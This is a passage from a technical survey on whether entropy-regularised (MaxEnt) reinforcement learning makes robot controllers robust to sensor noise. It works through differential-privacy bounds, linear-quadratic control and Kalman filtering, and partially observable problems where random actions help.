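The policy with the highest temperature loses only 4% of its reward to the noise, but its reward without noise is just a tenth of the greedy policy's. The best temperature for this sensor is about 0.24. Someone who chose the policy with the lowest excess loss would pick α = 1 and get less than half of the available reward.

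Moderate temperatures do well here because the wrong reading is close to zero. At α = 0.1, the robot takes the better action 99.8% of the time when the reading is 0.3, almost as often as a greedy robot. When the reading is −0.1, it still takes the better action 12% of the time, while a greedy robot never does. The Gibbs policy gives one action a higher probability when the reading is further from zero, and in this example those readings are reliable.

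A different sensor reverses the ranking. Suppose the reading is 0.2 with probability 0.8 and −0.3 with probability 0.2. The average error is still zero, but the misleading reading now has the larger magnitude. The greedy policy earns 0.060, the policy at α = 0.1 earns 0.057, and the policy at α = 1 earns 0.010. The greedy policy is now the best choice, even though it again has the largest excess loss and the policy at α = 1 has the smallest.

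In the first case, the benefit comes from responding to a weak reading with a weak action, not from randomness. If the robot could choose any strength u between −1 and 1 and earn u × s, a deterministic robot that set u = tanh(o/α) would earn the same average reward. Knowing what errors the sensor makes would help far more. If s is always 0.1 or −0.1 and the error is always 0.2 or −0.2, the four possible readings are all different, so a robot that had learned this could work out s from any reading and earn 0.1 every time.

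The example also shows that the performance bound can be loose. At α = 1, the limit on TV is 0.1, and the largest actual shift is 0.0997. For a single decision with rewards of at most 0.1, the theorem limits the loss to 0.02, which is about 50 times the true loss and twice the reward the policy could lose. The true loss is small because one reading raises the probability of the better action and the other lowers it by nearly the same amount, so the shifts nearly cancel on average. The bound uses only the sizes of the shifts because it can't rely on this cancellation when an adversary chooses the errors.

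### Pacelli and Majumdar's use of differential privacy

*Robust Control Under Uncertainty via Bounded Rationality and Differential Privacy* (Pacelli and Majumdar, 2022) bases a method for designing controllers on this kind of sensitivity to observations. The work was motivated by robots with cameras and laser scanners. Engineers seldom have a formula for these sensors' errors, which makes it hard to design a controller that accounts for the errors in advance.

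They split the work into two problems. In the offline problem, the designer assumes that the controller will know the true state x and minimises expected cost plus a penalty for departing from a fixed reference controller q. For a single decision, the solution is

π(u|x) = q(u) exp(−Q(x, u)/α) / Z(x),

where Q(x, u) is the expected cost of action u, α is the weight on the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. In the online problem, the robot runs that same controller on an estimate of the state, which may be wrong. The designer wants to know how much the cost can rise.

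Differential privacy offers a way to describe how sensitive actions are to observations. Computer scientists developed it to publish statistics about a database without exposing any one person's record. A random procedure is private at level ε if changing one record multiplies the probability of any output by at most exp(ε). One standard procedure, the exponential mechanism, scores each possible output and selects it with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled score, which is the Gibbs formula. *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) sets out the correspondence, in which ε plays the role of the inverse temperature 1/α.

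In the controller, the state corresponds to the database and the action to the published output. By the sensitivity bound, two states a distance d apart give action probabilities that differ by a factor of at most exp(2Ld/α), so someone watching the actions could learn only a limited amount about the state. The same bound limits how much an error in the state can affect the actions. Pacelli and Majumdar connect this to bounded rationality, the idea that an agent decides with limited information, because privacy also limits how much state information the controller uses.

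A simple version of the cost argument runs as follows. Suppose the task lasts T steps and every estimate is within d of the truth. The error multiplies the probability of each action by at most exp(2Ld/α), so it multiplies the probability of a whole run by at most exp(2LdT/α). If costs are never negative,

J(noisy) ≤ exp(2LdT/α) × J(clean),

and the relative excess loss is at most exp(2LdT/α) − 1.

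Pacelli and Majumdar's Theorem 1 likewise bounds the controller's cost with a faulty estimator in terms of three quantities: the cost with a perfect estimator, which the designer can study offline; the size of the estimation errors, which depends on the sensor and the software that interprets its readings; and the privacy level, which the designer controls through the penalty. Raising the penalty improves privacy but usually increases the cost with a perfect estimator, so the best penalty depends on the expected errors.

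This structure resembles the separation principle of classical control. For linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, an engineer can design the estimator and the controller separately and still get the best combination. Pacelli and Majumdar offer an approximate version for problems where the classical principle does not hold. The designer needs to know only how large the sensor's errors can be, not how the sensor fails.

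The theorem is weak for long tasks because its bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the simple version above, with Ld/α = 0.05 and a task of 50 steps, each error shifts at most 2.5% of the action probability, yet the bound on the cost is 148 times the cost without errors. The bound is this large because it allows for the error at every step to favour the highest-cost run by the largest possible factor.

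The average log-ratio over actions is far smaller than the largest one, because the probabilities that rise offset the ones that fall. The first step of Eysenbach and Levine's proof implies a lower bound on return with noise that uses this average, D(s), instead of the largest log-ratio. For a Gibbs policy, D(s) is at most L²d²/(2α²), which is 0.00125 in this example. Over 50 steps, the bound guarantees a return of at least 94% of exp(E[log R]), where R is the total reward with a clean sensor.

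That calculation does not carry over to costs, however. A crash that happens in one run in a million barely affects an average log-ratio, but it can dominate the average cost if its own cost is high enough. The privacy argument covers such runs because it limits how much the probability of each run can change, which is also why it needs the exponential.

The bound in Theorem 1 can also be loose because it never falls below 1/β, where β is a positive constant in the analysis, even if the estimator is perfect. If a controller's true cost is below 1/β, the bound overstates that cost even without noise. Pacelli and Majumdar leave for future work the question of how tight the bound can be made.

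Two simulated problems illustrate the method. In the first, a robot navigates an environment with two gaps. In the second, a controller has to stabilise a planar quadrotor, a drone confined to a vertical plane. The tests with the drone's nonlinear dynamics consist of 100 trials. Both problems involve errors in the estimated state, so they are more relevant to sensor noise than most evidence for MaxEnt robustness.

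### Why the reference controller matters

Pacelli and Majumdar use relative-entropy regularisation with a fixed reference controller that need not be uniform, so these results are not evidence for an entropy bonus.

At a high temperature, an entropy bonus pushes the robot towards uniformly random actions, whereas a relative-entropy penalty pushes it towards the reference, and the designer can choose a sensible one. For a quadrotor, the reference could command the thrust needed to hover, with very little random variation. A controller close to that reference would be insensitive to its sensor readings even though its actions had very little entropy. The choice of reference can also change how strongly the controller corrects deviations, which separately changes the effect of noise.

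Insensitivity and randomness are separate properties. A robot that always steers straight ahead has zero entropy and perfect privacy, because its actions reveal nothing about the state. Another robot has four actions, and chooses evenly between the first two when it is left of the line and evenly between the other two when it is right of it. Its entropy is 0.69 in every state, yet each action reveals which side it is on, and a sensor error about the side makes it choose from the wrong pair. *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* also warns in a footnote that the privacy level need not rise and fall with entropy.

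The formula for the offline controller also assumes that the reference q does not depend on the state. If q depends on the observation, its sensitivity adds to the bound, and no penalty is large enough to remove it.

### When Q is steep or badly learned

The bound depends on the ratio L/α, so a high temperature doesn't protect the policy if Q is steep enough. Near the corridor wall, a centimetre may separate a safe turn from a collision, and the Q-values then change sharply over a distance that the sensor can't resolve. For this reason, Chakraborty and colleagues treat steepness and temperature as separate quantities. They also describe a trade-off in choosing the temperature. As α grows, the policy's sensitivity vanishes, but its objective can differ from the ordinary average reward by an amount proportional to α log n for n actions. As α approaches zero, the sensitivity rises towards its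 maximum wherever the best action depends on the state.

In practice, the relevant L is that of the robot's learned Q-values. Training without observation noise fits SAC's critics only to states the robot visited. A noisy reading can describe a state the robot never reached, where training does not ensure that the critic is accurate or smooth. Suppose the critic values a left turn 0.5 higher than a right turn at the robot's true position but, because of a learning error, values a right turn 0.5 higher one centimetre away. At α = 0.1, a one-centimetre sensor error reduces the chance of a left turn from 99.3% to 0.7%. At α = 1, the chance falls only from 62% to 38%, but the robot still favours the wrong turn.

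The bound also applies to SAC only to the extent that its Gaussian actor matches the Gibbs policy. In SAC with an entropy target, the bound weakens whenever training lowers α. For neural-network policies, Pedley and colleagues calculate a direct limit on the policy's steepness by multiplying the norms of the network's weight layers. They note that ordinary training can enlarge the weights, which raises this limit, and that the resulting guarantee can be loose.

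### What happens when the robot stops sampling

All of these guarantees compare probability distributions over actions and rely on those distributions having some spread. They don't apply if the robot always takes its average or most likely action.

For a Gaussian policy of width w, Pedley and colleagues use the bound

TV ≤ m / (w√(2π)),

where m is the distance by which a wrong reading moves the policy's mean. If m is 0.1, the limit is 0.08 for a width of 0.5 and 0.80 for a width of 0.05. As w approaches zero, the expression grows without limit, while TV itself can never exceed 1. For a deterministic policy, TV equals 1 as soon as the action changes at all, whether the steering angle moves by a thousandth of a degree or by ninety. The theorem of Huan Zhang and colleagues then promises nothing, even if the change in angle is harmless.

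With two discrete actions, always taking the most likely action removes the actual protection against noise as well as the formal guarantee. In the example with rewards of +s and −s, the most likely action is the greedy one at every temperature, so a robot that always takes it loses the full 0.1 to the noise, as the greedy robot does, even if its policy has α = 1.

Mean-action policies may still benefit from a higher training temperature in some other way. *Viability of Future Actions* reports that simulated one-legged hoppers, controlled by their policies' most likely actions, succeeded more often under large disturbances when trained at higher temperatures. The sensitivity bound can't explain that result. For some linear systems, however, one can calculate exactly how the entropy bonus changes the policy's mean action.

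## An exact calculation for linear control

A control problem has an exact solution if the next state is a linear function of the current state and action and the cost is quadratic. In such problems, an entropy bonus doesn't change the policy's mean action, so it doesn't protect the policy against sensor noise.

Reduce the corridor robot to a single number x, its offset from the centre line. At each step it makes a sideways correction u, and a random bump w moves it as well:

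x′ = x + u + w.

The bumps, which engineers call process noise, have mean zero and variance W. The cost at each step is x² + u², so it grows with both the robot's distance from the centre and the size of its correction. The robot has to minimise its average cost per step over a long run.

Suppose that starting from offset x adds Px² to the robot's future costs. The robot should then choose u to minimise x² + u² + P(x + u)². The best choice is u = −Kx, where the feedback gain K is P/(1+P). Substituting this back gives the Riccati equation, the standard equation of linear control, which here becomes P² = P + 1. The positive solution is P = 1.618, so K = 0.618. The robot corrects about 62% of its offset at each step, and its average cost is PW, or 1.618W.

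With these values,

x² + u² + P(x + u)² = Px² + (1+P)(u + Kx)².

An action that differs from the best one by d therefore adds 2.618d² to the total cost over the present and later steps, whatever causes the difference.

### What the entropy bonus changes

With the bonus, the Gibbs policy is proportional to exp(−(1+P)(u + Kx)²/α), which is a Gaussian with mean −Kx and variance

α / (2(1+P)).

The gain is still 0.618. A Gaussian's entropy depends only on its width, so moving its centre doesn't change the bonus. The best width is also the same at every offset, so the robot can't get a larger bonus by moving to a different position.

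A robot that takes the mean action behaves exactly like one trained without the entropy bonus. Sampling actions instead lowers the expected task reward by 1+P times the variance, which is α/2 per step.

Wang, Zariphopoulou and Zhou (2018), in *Exploration versus exploitation in reinforcement learning*, proved the corresponding result in continuous time. The mean action is the same as the classical controller's, and the temperature affects only the variance. The randomness reduces the total discounted reward by α/(2ρ), where ρ is the discount rate, and this loss does not depend on the dynamics or the reward. Zhu, Gao and Li (2026), in *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control*, give a discrete-time version with discounting and any number of state variables. They show that this linear-Gaussian policy is the best of all admissible random policies, even if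 the bumps are not Gaussian. For tasks of fixed length, *Maximum entropy optimal density control of discrete-time linear systems and Schrödinger bridges* (2022) describes the solution as the ordinary linear controller with independent Gaussian noise added.

### Adding sensor noise

Now let the sensor report x + ε, where ε has variance σ² and is independent from step to step. A robot that treats the reading as the truth misses its intended action by Kε. The extra cost is 2.618 × 0.618² × σ², which is exactly 1.0σ². The temperature does not appear in this calculation, so

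average cost = 1.618W + 1.0σ² + α/2 (sampled actions).

A higher temperature still makes the action probabilities less sensitive to a wrong reading. At α = 0.02, a one-unit error in the reading moves nearly all of the probability to other actions, while at α = 2 it moves 38%. But the centre of the distribution shifts by 0.618 in both cases, and with a quadratic cost this shift determines the loss.

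With W = σ² = 1, sampled deployment gives these results.

| Temperature α | Cost, accurate sensor | Cost, noisy sensor | Excess loss | Relative excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.618 | 2.618 | 1.000 | 62% |
| 2 | 2.618 | 3.618 | 1.000 | 38% |
| 20 | 11.618 | 12.618 | 1.000 | 9% |

The noise adds the same amount to the cost in every row. The percentage in the last column falls only because the robot's own random actions raise the cost that this amount is divided by, so the fall does not show that the bonus makes the robot more robust. Anything else that adds a constant cost, such as a heavier battery, would also lower the percentage.

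Relative excess loss, which Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues use in their experiments, should therefore be read alongside the two costs it is calculated from. If the noise-free cost rises with temperature, the percentage falls partly because its denominator has grown. Also testing the mean action helps because it removes the direct cost of sampling. In this example, the mean action's relative excess loss is 62% at every temperature.

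### Replacing the bonus with a reference policy

Suppose that training instead penalises the robot by α times the relative entropy between its policy and a fixed reference, a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one. The relative entropy contains the same entropy term as before, plus the average of −log q(u), where q is the reference density. Here −log q(u) is u²/2 plus a constant, so with α = 2 this average adds u² to the cost of every step.

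The robot now trains as if the cost were x² + 2u². The Riccati equation becomes P² = P + 2, so P = 2 and the gain is P/(2+P) = 0.5. Enami and Kashima (2025), in *On Policy Stochasticity in Mutual Information Optimal Control of Linear Systems*, show that in general a fixed Gaussian reference adds a cost on the control input, proportional to the temperature and inversely proportional to the reference's variance. As that variance grows, the added cost vanishes and the ordinary gain returns, as with a plain entropy bonus.

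With mean-action deployment and the original cost x² + u², a robot with a gain of 0.5 has an average cost of

1.667W + 0.667σ².

It has a slightly higher cost than the standard controller when the sensor is accurate, but sensor noise adds a third less to its cost. Its total cost is lower once σ² exceeds about 0.146W. At W = σ² = 1, its total is 2.333, compared with 2.618 for the standard controller.

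This improvement does not come from randomness, since doubling the penalty on corrections, with no entropy term, would give the same deterministic controller. If the robot samples from its trained policy, which has a variance of 0.25, its cost rises by 0.667 to 3.000, and it again does worse than the standard controller.

The relative measure also ranks these robots badly. The sampled robot trained with the plain bonus at α = 2 has a relative excess loss of 38%, against 40% for the mean-action robot trained with the reference, but its cost with the noisy sensor is higher, at 3.618 against 2.333.

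A different reference can make the robot more sensitive to sensor noise than one trained with no penalty. If the reference has mean −x, which would cancel the whole offset at once, then at α = 2 the gain rises to 0.732 and the mean-action cost becomes 1.655W + 1.423σ².

The gain also depends on the temperature α. With the zero-mean reference and W = σ² = 1, an α near 5 gives the best gain for a memoryless linear policy, about 0.41. At α = 50 the gain falls to 0.18 and the cost rises to 3.32, because the robot hardly responds to its offset.

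Enami and Kashima also study training that chooses the reference along with the policy. The penalty then measures how much information the action carries about the state. The best policy is random and responds to the state at low temperatures, but at sufficiently high temperatures it becomes deterministic and ignores the state, so it is no longer sensitive to observations. In their numerical example, a two-dimensional system controlled for five steps, the variance of the reference shrinks towards zero at a temperature of 10,000.

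### Estimating the position from past readings

All the robots so far act only on the latest reading. Engineers usually handle a noisy sensor with a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the state. At each step it predicts the new position from the old estimate and the robot's action, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading.

For W = σ² = 1, the filter moves its estimate 0.618 of the way from its prediction to the new reading. The estimate's error has a variance of 0.618, compared with 1 for a raw reading. The robot applies its ordinary gain to the estimate and needs no retraining, because the size of the estimation error does not depend on the controller. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that this is because the filter takes the robot's action as an input and can subtract its effect. The average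 cost is 1.618 + 0.618 = 2.236, the lowest any controller using these readings can reach if the noise is Gaussian.

This table compares the options for W = 1.

| Controller | Cost, σ² = 0 | Cost, σ² = 1 | Cost, σ² = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gain, raw reading | 1.618 | 2.618 | 11.618 |
| Entropy bonus, α = 2, sampled | 2.618 | 3.618 | 12.618 |
| N(0,1) reference, α = 2, mean action | 1.667 | 2.333 | 8.333 |
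| Best memoryless gain for each sensor | 1.618 | 2.261 | 4.442 |
| Kalman filter, standard gain | 1.618 | 2.236 | 4.320 |

The best memoryless gain performs nearly as well as the filter. When the gain is low, the robot's position is the sum of many small corrections, so the position itself averages out the sensor errors. But choosing the best gain, like designing the filter, requires knowing how noisy the sensor is. Clean training doesn't provide this information. The N(0,1) reference helped here because it happened to move the gain in the right direction.

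Fox and Tishby (2016), in *Minimum-Information LQG Control Part I*, study memoryless linear controllers that can use only a limited amount of information from each reading. Their controller converts the reading into an estimate of the state, which shrinks a noisy reading towards zero. It then shrinks the estimate further, adds noise, and applies a feedback gain. If the penalty on information is high enough, the controller does not use the sensor. The shrinking protects it from sensor error, while the added noise comes from the limited channel. Their equation for how present errors affect future costs omits a term when the sensor is noisy. With unlimited information, the published equations give a gain of 0.48 in the present example and a cost of 2.31, slightly above the true minimum of 2.261.

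Memory helps more when the sensor misses part of the state. In *Minimum-Information LQG Control Part II*, Fox and Tishby (2016) simulate two masses connected by springs and dampers, with sensors for the positions but not the velocities. A controller with memory can infer the velocities from successive positions and eventually controls all four modes of motion, whereas a memoryless one controls at most two and generally has a higher cost.

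Published figures for filters can differ depending on when the controller receives each reading. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) follows a common convention in which readings arrive one step late. In the example with W = σ² = 1, that delay raises the filter's cost from 2.236 to 3.236, which is higher than the standard memoryless robot's cost with an up-to-date reading.

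### Action limits and nonlinear systems

The gain stays fixed only if the robot can choose corrections of any size. Suppose corrections must lie between −1 and 1. The Gibbs policy is then a Gaussian cut off at those limits, which moves its mean. For a single decision at x = 1, with the same action values as before, the mean action is −0.61 at α = 0.2 and −0.35 at α = 2. The mean approaches zero, the middle of the range, as α grows.

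The uniform distribution over the allowed actions now acts as the reference policy, so the plain entropy bonus can lower the gain and reduce the loss from sensor noise. The benefit depends on where the limits are. If the range ran from −1 to 3, a high temperature would pull the mean action towards 1, away from the centre line.

One-sided limits have a similar effect. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Regime-Switching Stochastic Control*, study an investor whose spending c must be positive, and find that the best random policy for spending is a Gamma distribution. If the value of spending c has the form a log c − bc, the distribution peaks at a/b at every temperature α, but its mean, (a + α)/b, rises with α.

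These cases matter for SAC, whose actions are normally bounded. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) describes the common method of drawing an action from a Gaussian and squashing or clipping it into the allowed range. This lowers the entropy, and squashing lowers it more when the Gaussian is centred near a limit. The entropy bonus therefore pushes SAC's mean away from the limits.

The result can fail for nonlinear systems even without action limits. Wang and colleagues note that the best policy stays Gaussian if the dynamics are linear in the action and the reward is quadratic in it, no matter how both depend on the state, but the mean can now change with temperature. If the reward penalizes corrections less in one part of the corridor than in another, the best policy is more random there and collects a larger entropy bonus, so the robot has a reason to steer towards that part.

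*Viability of Future Actions* shows that, when the state is constrained, an entropy-regularised controller tends to avoid states in which many actions are forbidden, because its entropy there is limited. This changes its most likely action as well as its randomness. The paper analyses the effect as protection against errors in the action, but a robot that stays further from a wall for this reason would also have more room for error in its position reading.

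Outside linear-Gaussian problems, the standard gain with a filter need not be optimal either. *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (2025) points out that a robot whose actions affect what it can observe has to weigh the immediate cost of each action against the information it brings. A penalty on state information can also change the whole route. In Pacelli and Majumdar's two-gap navigation problem, the robot took a direct path when it could use plenty of information about its position. With less information, it took a longer path through the wider gap, where an error in position mattered less.

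## Proofs that random actions can help when observations are ambiguous

If a robot can see the true state, some deterministic policy is always among the best, so acting randomly gains nothing. Randomness can help when two states look the same. Problems in which the agent sees only part of the state are called partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), and in some of them a memoryless robot does far better by choosing actions at random. The benefit comes from the randomness itself, so it applies only to robots that sample their actions at run time.

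### Two junctions that look the same

Suppose the building has two junctions, each with a charger for the robot down one branch and a dead end down the other. The charger is on the left at one junction and on the right at the other, but the robot's camera shows the same picture at both. After a wrong turn, the robot returns to the same junction and chooses again.

A robot that always turns left reaches the charger at once from the first junction and never from the second. A robot that turns left or right with equal probability reaches it from either. Let N be its average number of tries. It always makes one try, and half the time it ends up back where it started, so

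N = 1 + N/2, which gives N = 2.

It is still searching after ten tries only about once in a thousand runs.

Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015) describe a similar maze in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*. The agent senses only its immediate surroundings, and two cells look identical. If it always makes the same move in both, it loops forever without reaching the reward, so it has to choose randomly between east and west.

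Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) proved in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that the best random memoryless policy can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one. Their example has two identical-looking states and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A earns a reward of R and leads to the second state, while B earns −R and leaves the state unchanged. In the second state, B earns R and leads back to the first, while A earns −R and leaves the state unchanged.

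An agent that always chooses A earns R at most once and −R at every later step. An agent that picks A or B with equal probability earns zero on average. With a discount factor γ above one half, the random agent's advantage is

R(2γ − 1)/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9, the returns are as follows.

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Best deterministic memoryless policy | −8R |
| A or B with equal probability | 0 |
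| A and B in turn | 8R or 10R, depending on the starting state |
| Best policy that sees the state | 10R |

The advantage is "arbitrarily" large because R can be any size. It is 40% of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, which is 20R. The junction example shows a stronger contrast because one robot needs two tries on average and the other may never succeed.

Montúfar and colleagues also proved a limit on how much randomness a memoryless agent needs. A deterministic policy uses one action for each reading. At least one optimal memoryless policy uses at most U(n − 1) additional actions in total, where n is the number of actions and U is the number of ambiguous readings (those that more than one state can produce). Their maze has four moves and two ambiguous readings, so the limit is six. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*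 (2021) proves that the agent needs no randomness at a reading that only one state can produce. An entropy bonus, however, rewards randomness at every reading.

### A hidden goal and the square-root rule

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) connected this kind of problem to MaxEnt training. The paper also contains an early version of their result on reward adversaries. In their setting, the goal is hidden rather than the state, as when a cookie is in one of two jars. The agent has beliefs about which jar holds the cookie and keeps trying until it finds it, but it doesn't remember which jars it has tried.

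Let p(a) be the agent's belief that option a is right, and π(a) the probability that it chooses a on each try. If a is right, the agent needs 1/π(a) tries on average. Averaged over its beliefs, the number of tries is

Σ p(a)/π(a).

To minimise this while keeping the probabilities summing to one, differentiate with a multiplier λ and set the result to zero:

−p(a)/π(a)² + λ = 0.

So π(a) is proportional to the square root of p(a). If the beliefs are 0.8 and 0.2, the square roots are in the ratio 2 to 1, and the agent should choose the more likely option two thirds of the time.

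| Rule | Chance of choosing the likelier option | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the likelier option | 1 | Infinite |
| Match the beliefs | 0.8 | 0.8/0.8 + 0.2/0.2 = 2 |
| Use the square roots | 2/3 | 0.8/(2/3) + 0.2/(1/3) = 1.8 |
| Choose evenly | 1/2 | 2 |

The first rule succeeds immediately 80% of the time and never succeeds otherwise. Matching the beliefs is no better than ignoring them, since both rules take n tries on average with n options. *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling* (Schneier, 2010) quotes a paper with the same finding about security screening. Screening people in proportion to their prior probability wastes effort by repeatedly checking the same innocent people, and square-root sampling is the best rule.

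The derivation is correct apart from a small slip in the definition of regret. Eysenbach and Levine define regret as the number of failed tries, but their formula also counts the successful one. This adds one to every policy's regret, so the best policy stays the same.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) derives the same rule and gives a formula for agents that discount later failures. For beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, the formula implies that the agent should choose the likelier option with probability (1 + γ)/(3γ), which is 0.67 at γ = 1 and 0.70 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5 or below, the agent should always choose the likelier option.

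The link to MaxEnt training comes from the Gibbs formula. At α = 1, the policy is proportional to exp(r(a)), which equals the square root of p(a) if the reward is

r(a) = ½ log p(a).

MaxEnt training therefore solves the hidden-goal problem if the designer supplies this reward. Eysenbach and Levine extend the result to tasks with many steps by replacing actions with whole paths, provided some policy can produce the required distribution of paths. They acknowledge that their proof doesn't show how to obtain the reward.

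They also ran a simulation on ten randomly generated problems with five options each, and MaxEnt training converged to the policy that needs the fewest tries. But they calculated the rewards from the beliefs using the formula above, so the simulation confirms the algebra but doesn't test whether an ordinary task reward would produce the right amount of randomness.

Conversely, any Gibbs policy for a single choice is the best memoryless policy for some set of beliefs, namely those proportional to exp(2r(a)/α). If the correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, a temperature of 1 suits an agent that considers one option 7.4 times as likely as the other, and a temperature of 0.1 suits odds of about 485 million to one. If the true odds are 4 to 1, the first policy happens to be nearly optimal and the second is far too deterministic.

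### Whether the sensor repeats its mistakes

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues model a system with Gaussian sensor noise as a POMDP, so results about POMDPs apply to it in principle. But the examples so far depend on an ambiguity that stays the same however often the agent tries. Sensor noise often changes from one reading to the next, which affects whether random actions help.

Suppose each junction now has a sign pointing to the charger. The robot trains on single attempts with an accurate view of the sign, earning 1 for the correct turn and 0 for the wrong one. Its camera later develops a fault and misreads the sign 20% of the time. A persistent fault repeats the same misreading on every attempt in a run, as a dirty lens might. With a fresh fault, each attempt has an independent 20% chance of a misreading. The table gives the average number of attempts.

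| Robot | Accurate camera | Persistent fault | Fresh fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the sign it sees | 1.00 | Infinite | 1.25 |
| MaxEnt, α = 0.1, sampled | 1.00 | About 4,400 | 1.25 |
| MaxEnt, α = 1, sampled | 1.37 | 1.84 | 1.57 |
| Remembers which branch failed | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

With the persistent fault, the MaxEnt robot at α = 1 does far better than the deterministic one, even though its training included no observation errors. When the camera works, the MaxEnt robot needs 0.37 more tries than the deterministic one.

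With the fresh fault, the deterministic robot needs fewer tries than either MaxEnt robot, because the camera's own errors keep it from repeating a wrong turn forever. But the MaxEnt robot at α = 1 has a lower excess loss, since the fault adds 0.20 tries to its total, compared with 0.25 for the deterministic robot.

Fresh noise can supply all the randomness a deterministic policy needs. If a position sensor has continuous Gaussian noise, the sixth decimal of its reading is effectively random, so a deterministic policy could turn left when that digit is even and right when it is odd. Such a controller would be impractical, but it shows that the best random memoryless policy has almost no advantage over the best deterministic one under this kind of noise. The linear-control example had noise of this kind, and random actions only worsened performance.

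### What memory can replace

The robot in the table's last row follows the sign first and takes the other branch if that fails. Ghosh and colleagues prove that trying options from most to least likely is the best strategy when the agent can remember its failures. For beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, this strategy takes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 tries on average, compared with 1.8 for the square-root rule.

They also show the problem in a trained network. An agent had to keep guessing the label of a clothing image until it was right, losing one point for each wrong guess. When trained with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns a deterministic policy, it repeated the same wrong label indefinitely on some new images. Two modified versions performed better. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other eliminated labels in turn. The agent's uncertainty came from limited training data, not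 from unclear images.

Eysenbach and Levine use the example of a physician who tries one treatment after another until the patient recovers. A real physician would keep notes and would not prescribe a failed drug again at random. In the appendix, they acknowledge that the no-memory assumption is strong, but call it realistic when a failure gives no information about which task is the true one.

Tracking the time can also help an agent. Singh and colleagues' agent earns at least 8R by alternating its two actions, which requires it only to track the time. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) gives an example in which an agent moves along a row of cells, many of which look alike. The best possible return is 10. A fixed deterministic policy that uses only the current observation earns at most 4.02. Cycling through three such policies raises this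 to 7.48, and cycling through nine raises it to 9.61, with no random actions.

Researchers who study controllers for logical games call using random actions in place of memory "trading memory for randomness". In one game in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a deterministic player needs memory to win, but a memoryless player can win with probability one by choosing randomly between two moves. According to *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), randomness usually helps most when a controller has much less memory than the best strategy uses.

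Randomness only partly substitutes for memory, however. A theorem in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) implies that an agent can't come close to the best performance if its memory merges histories that call for different confident predictions. An agent that forgets which branch failed merges such histories.

*Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) reviews several studies that found random memoryless policies outperform deterministic ones, along with more recent experiments that cast doubt on how general this is. Deterministic policies that use a long enough stretch of past observations can come arbitrarily close to the best return. For a robot with a noisy sensor, a filter or a network with memory is therefore a more direct remedy than random actions, as the Kalman filter was in the linear example.

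### Randomness in the wrong places

A memoryless agent needs randomness only where its observations don't determine the best action. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an agent that acts randomly everywhere can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. In their construction, the agent must turn the same way at every junction in a series to reach the goal. Its observations don't show whether the correct way is left or right, and a failed attempt sends it back to the start.

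The best memoryless policy chooses each direction with equal probability at the first junction and then keeps turning the same way, which it can do because its position reveals its first turn. It needs two attempts on average. With 20 junctions, an agent that follows this policy but has a 10% chance of a wrong turn at each junction after the first needs about 15 attempts. An agent that chooses each direction with equal probability at every junction needs about a million.

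The MaxEnt objective makes the Gibbs policy most random in states where the actions have similar soft Q-values, so a mistake there loses little value. These need not be the states that the sensor will confuse. During clean training, the robot always sees the sign correctly, so it cannot learn that the sign is the part of the scene its camera will later misread.

Ghosh and colleagues' alternative, LEEP, trains several policies on different samples of the training levels and combines them into one that can act randomly where they disagree. On unseen levels of four video games, LEEP scored higher than PPO with an entropy bonus on three games and about the same on the fourth. The experiment tested unfamiliar levels rather than faulty sensors, but it supports their argument that randomness should follow the agent's uncertainty.

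### When there is no second try

The square-root rule assumes that the only consequence of a wrong choice is having to try again. If the wrong branch leads to a stairwell and the robot falls, only the first choice matters. With beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, always choosing the likelier branch succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the square-root rule. This is consistent with the discounted formula, for which the best policy at γ = 0 is deterministic.

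When the robot can't tell two states apart, the best action is sometimes one that would be wrong in both if it could. Montúfar and colleagues note that an agent may have to choose such an action to avoid a catastrophe, and Ghosh and colleagues give a simple example that applies to the junction. Suppose the correct turn earns 1, the wrong turn earns −2 and waiting earns 0. If both directions are equally likely to be correct, each turn earns −0.5 on average, so the robot should always wait.

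Training with an accurate sign doesn't teach the robot to wait when the sign is useless. A deterministic robot trained this way always turns, so it earns −0.5 on average if the sign later becomes useless. A MaxEnt robot trained the same way at temperature α = 1 earns −0.37 because it waits about a quarter of the time. Even at the best temperature, about 4.3, it earns −0.33.

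## An experiment that varies the entropy bonus and then adds observation noise

The proofs do not establish whether an entropy bonus makes a trained neural network more resistant to sensor noise. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues ran the most direct test so far. They trained PPO agents with accurate sensors, varying only the entropy coefficient, and then added Gaussian noise to the readings. Agents trained with a moderate bonus had a lower relative excess loss than those trained without one. However, the bonus was active only early in training, and the paper does not report the agents' costs, so readers cannot tell which agents controlled the systems best.

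### Two chaotic systems

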